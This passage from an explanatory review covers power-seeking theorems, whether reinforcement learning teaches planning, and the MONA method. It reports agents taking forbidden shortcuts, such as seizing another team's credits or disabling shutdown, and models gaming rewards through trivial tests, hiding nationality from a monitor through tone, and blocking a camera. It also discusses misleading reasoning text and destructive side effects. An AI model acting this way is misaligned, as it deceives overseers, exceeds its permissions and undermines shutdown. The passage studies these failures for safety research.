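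The second option seems right, and it undermines reading "three quarters of reward functions" as a probability. Thorstad adds that he values helping an old lady across the street above robbing her. A person with those two values swapped is possible, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have been that person. Likewise, an agent whose training rewards good conduct may be unlikely to end up with permuted values.

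A narrower argument still holds despite these objections because it doesn't depend on counting goals. An agent trying to finish a task can't finish it after someone shuts it down. Whether the agent resists shutdown depends on how much weight it gives to the task and to the wishes of the people who want it to stop.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, accepts that power is a convergent goal in some sense, but points out that an agent's options often can't be ranked by how much power they bring, in which case the theorem predicts nothing. He expects it to predict behavior better for agents that have a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. A coding agent with a test suite and a turn limit is far from having such a chance.

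### Whether reinforcement learning teaches planning

The theorems assume agents that already act for the long run. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, a forum essay from the time of OpenAI's o3 model, suggests how training might produce such agents. Training a model only to imitate text does little to encourage planning, because it rewards only good next-token predictions. Rewarding final results encourages planning, along with any reasoning text that helps to get the result, even if that text misrepresents how the model reached its answer.

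One commenter argued that developers were using reinforcement learning to get correct answers, which is less worrying than rewarding a model for what it achieves in the world. The essay's author agreed but expected the second kind to become common soon, as it since has with agentic training. Another commenter prefers a weaker model that reasons in readable text to a stronger one that does all its reasoning internally. The essay's author doubts that the text stays trustworthy under pressure for results.

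The third reply concerns why training on human feedback should be exempt, since it is also reinforcement learning. The author answers that planning helps much more with hard problems than with writing a passage that a user will like. That is plausible, but it implies that the pressure to plan comes from the task rather than the algorithm.

Turner, the first author of the power-seeking theorem, goes further in *Think carefully before calling RL policies “agents”*. He argues that the field's habit of calling every trained policy an agent makes an open empirical question look settled. He still leans towards the view that reinforcement learning combines a model's pretrained abilities in the pursuit of goals. A commenter thinks he concedes too little, because a system that keeps learning during use adapts to its environment in pursuit of reward. On this view, reinforcement learning's link to agency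 is fairly direct, although a frozen policy may lack it.

In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) say that a policy plans towards a goal if it represents possible outcomes internally, predicts which actions lead to them, and consistently uses those predictions to reach the outcomes it favors. They cite experiments in which networks learned to plan routes without a built-in planner, but consider it an open question how much existing policies plan this way.

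Multi-turn training doesn't always improve foresight. In the Frozen Lake comparison described earlier, a small model trained on delayed rewards got better at recovering from errors but chose slightly worse moves in ordinary states.

### Testing agents with forbidden shortcuts

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) measured what agents do when a shortcut would help them. Each of its seven terminal tasks has an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking credits from another team's budget, overriding maintenance controls or disabling the process that will shut a machine down. Eight versions of each task vary conditions such as monitoring, stakes and permission. Ten models attempted every version three times, and a program checked the system's state for signs of the shortcut.

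Agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models account for 57 of those runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. The table gives the counts for six of the conditions, calculated from the reported differences.

| Condition | Shortcuts in 210 runs |
|---|---|
| Forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| Same, but success is critical | 4 |
| Rules are vague | 14 |
| Allowed and useful | 17 |
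| Allowed but useless | 1 |
| Forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

The drop from 17 to 1 is the best evidence that usefulness drives the behavior, because the rules allowed the shortcut in both conditions. Telling the agent that success was critical made no difference. In one task with a blocked route, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

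Most of this looks like an agent trying to finish its current job. In 74 of the 83 cases confirmed by transcript review, the agent tried the official route first. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent planning against the user. In a follow-up with the two Gemini models on blocked tasks, adding a policy reminder cut use of the shortcut from 13 of 18 runs to 4 of 18. Stating the boundary in the prompt, or giving the agent a way to report the obstacle, worked equally well.

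The study can't tell whether reinforcement learning caused any of this. The ten models differ in size, data and every stage of training.

### Following one model through training

In *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), Yufei He and colleagues ask whether models trained with reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Their benchmark, InstrumentalEval, has 76 written scenarios about behaviors such as a model evading shutdown, copying itself or hiding unwanted conduct. A second model judges each response.

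Comparing finished models on such a benchmark would again mix the effects of reinforcement learning with those of other differences between the models. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, therefore ran the benchmark on 16 saved versions of a single model, OLMo-3-7B-Think.

| Stage of training | Responses judged instrumental |
|---|---|
| After imitating demonstrations | 25.0% |
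| After learning from pairs of better and worse responses | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, final version | 11.8% |

Alparslan and colleagues describe the rate as rising early in training and then falling below the first row. But reinforcement learning came after the second row, so the fall from 38.2% to 11.8% is the more relevant comparison. The peak at step 200 is only six responses above the second row, and two judge models agreed on just 55% of the labels at that step. In a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family, the rate fell from 35.5% after imitation to 22.4% at the end of training.

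This design isolates the stage of training much better than *Instrumental Choices* does, but cutting off responses at 1,024 tokens could still distort the result. A reasoning model can use up that limit before it produces an answer. If reinforcement learning made the reasoning longer, that alone could have lowered the later rates.

The larger limitation is that OLMo was rewarded for single answers that a program could check, so nothing the model did could help it in a later turn. A decline under those conditions doesn't conflict with an argument about long horizons. To test that argument, researchers would have to run something like *Instrumental Choices* on one model before and after agentic training, and vary the length of the training episodes.

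### MONA: judging each step in advance

If distant rewards create the incentive, a developer can stop passing them back. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*. An overseer, who may be a person or another model, judges how useful each step looks for the rest of the task. The trainer then maximizes only

$$r_{\text{MONA}}(s_i,a_i) = r^I(s_i,a_i) + r^A(s_i,a_i)$$

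where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ the overseer's approval. No reward from a later step counts towards this one. In the tree, an agent trained this way would no longer gain anything from the hallway because of the rooms behind it, unless the overseer approved of going there.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to control its current state and reward, but not later ones. It still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step.

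The MONA paper tested the method in three settings. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on how demanding they were. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write trivially easy tests, so it earned a high measured reward even though its programs did badly on better, held-out tests. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better programs.

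In the second, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model conveyed nationality through tone, describing a Welsh applicant's finances more favorably than those of an otherwise identical English applicant. MONA reached roughly the best score possible without using nationality. The behavior of the model with ordinary training also supports the concern raised in the essay that text can carry hidden information once training rewards the final result.

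The third setting is a gridworld where the agent should push one box into a hole, but can block a camera and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in the original project's released PPO results, ordinary training led to the exploit in 91.5% of cases and the intended behavior in 7.7%. With MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%.

The approval for a step must not depend on what happens after it, because an overseer who judges steps by their results passes later reward back to them through the approval. When Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen model finish the loan task and used the resulting score as the approval, the hidden nationality signal came back.

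### What MONA gives up

A MONA agent learns only plans whose steps look good to the overseer in advance. In 2016, AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. AlphaGo would probably never have learned that move under MONA. Farquhar and colleagues expected MONA agents to earn less measured reward almost by definition. They advised against using the method on the systems of early 2025, because developers could usually still detect and fix those systems' reward hacks.

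Heath replaced the perfect overseer in the gridworld with a learned one. The best run showed no exploits, but the agent behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. The run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the agent had mostly not learned the task yet. The 11.9% figure therefore isn't a fair estimate of how much performance is lost by using a learned overseer.

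MONA deliberately removes part of the sequential structure. The environment still responds to each action, and the policy can still react to those responses, but the optimizer treats every step as a contextual bandit whose context is the history so far. *COBALT* made a similar reduction for programming tasks because a bad draft does no lasting harm there. MONA applies it where actions do have lasting effects, and relies on the overseer to judge them. The policy therefore no longer learns from delayed results, which is the kind of learning that credit assignment methods were designed to improve.

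It does not protect against a harmful action that fits into a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that recognizes the tests and returns the stored answers. A coding agent can write an entire script in one turn, so a developer would have to make the steps small enough for the overseer to understand each one.

### Side effects and unsafe exploration

A *side effect* is a change that the task didn't call for and the reward doesn't measure. If an agent fixes a bug but also deletes an unrelated folder, it can still get full reward when no test uses the folder. The sandbox then resets, so the deletion doesn't affect later episodes either.

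The theorem about power suggests a partial safeguard. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot crossing a room that contains a vase. Most reward functions make it optimal not to break the vase right away, because breaking it would rule out every future in which it is intact. But this depends on later rewards that could involve the vase, so a robot that earns points only for crossing quickly loses nothing by breaking it.

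*Unsafe exploration* is harm that an agent does while trying out actions. An agent can learn from a penalty for deleting a database only after it has deleted one, which is acceptable in a sandbox but not on a company's server. Farquhar and colleagues mention restricting agents to low-risk actions, for example by preventing a computer-using agent from permanently deleting a file. OpenAI's ban on internet access during frontier training is a similar restriction.
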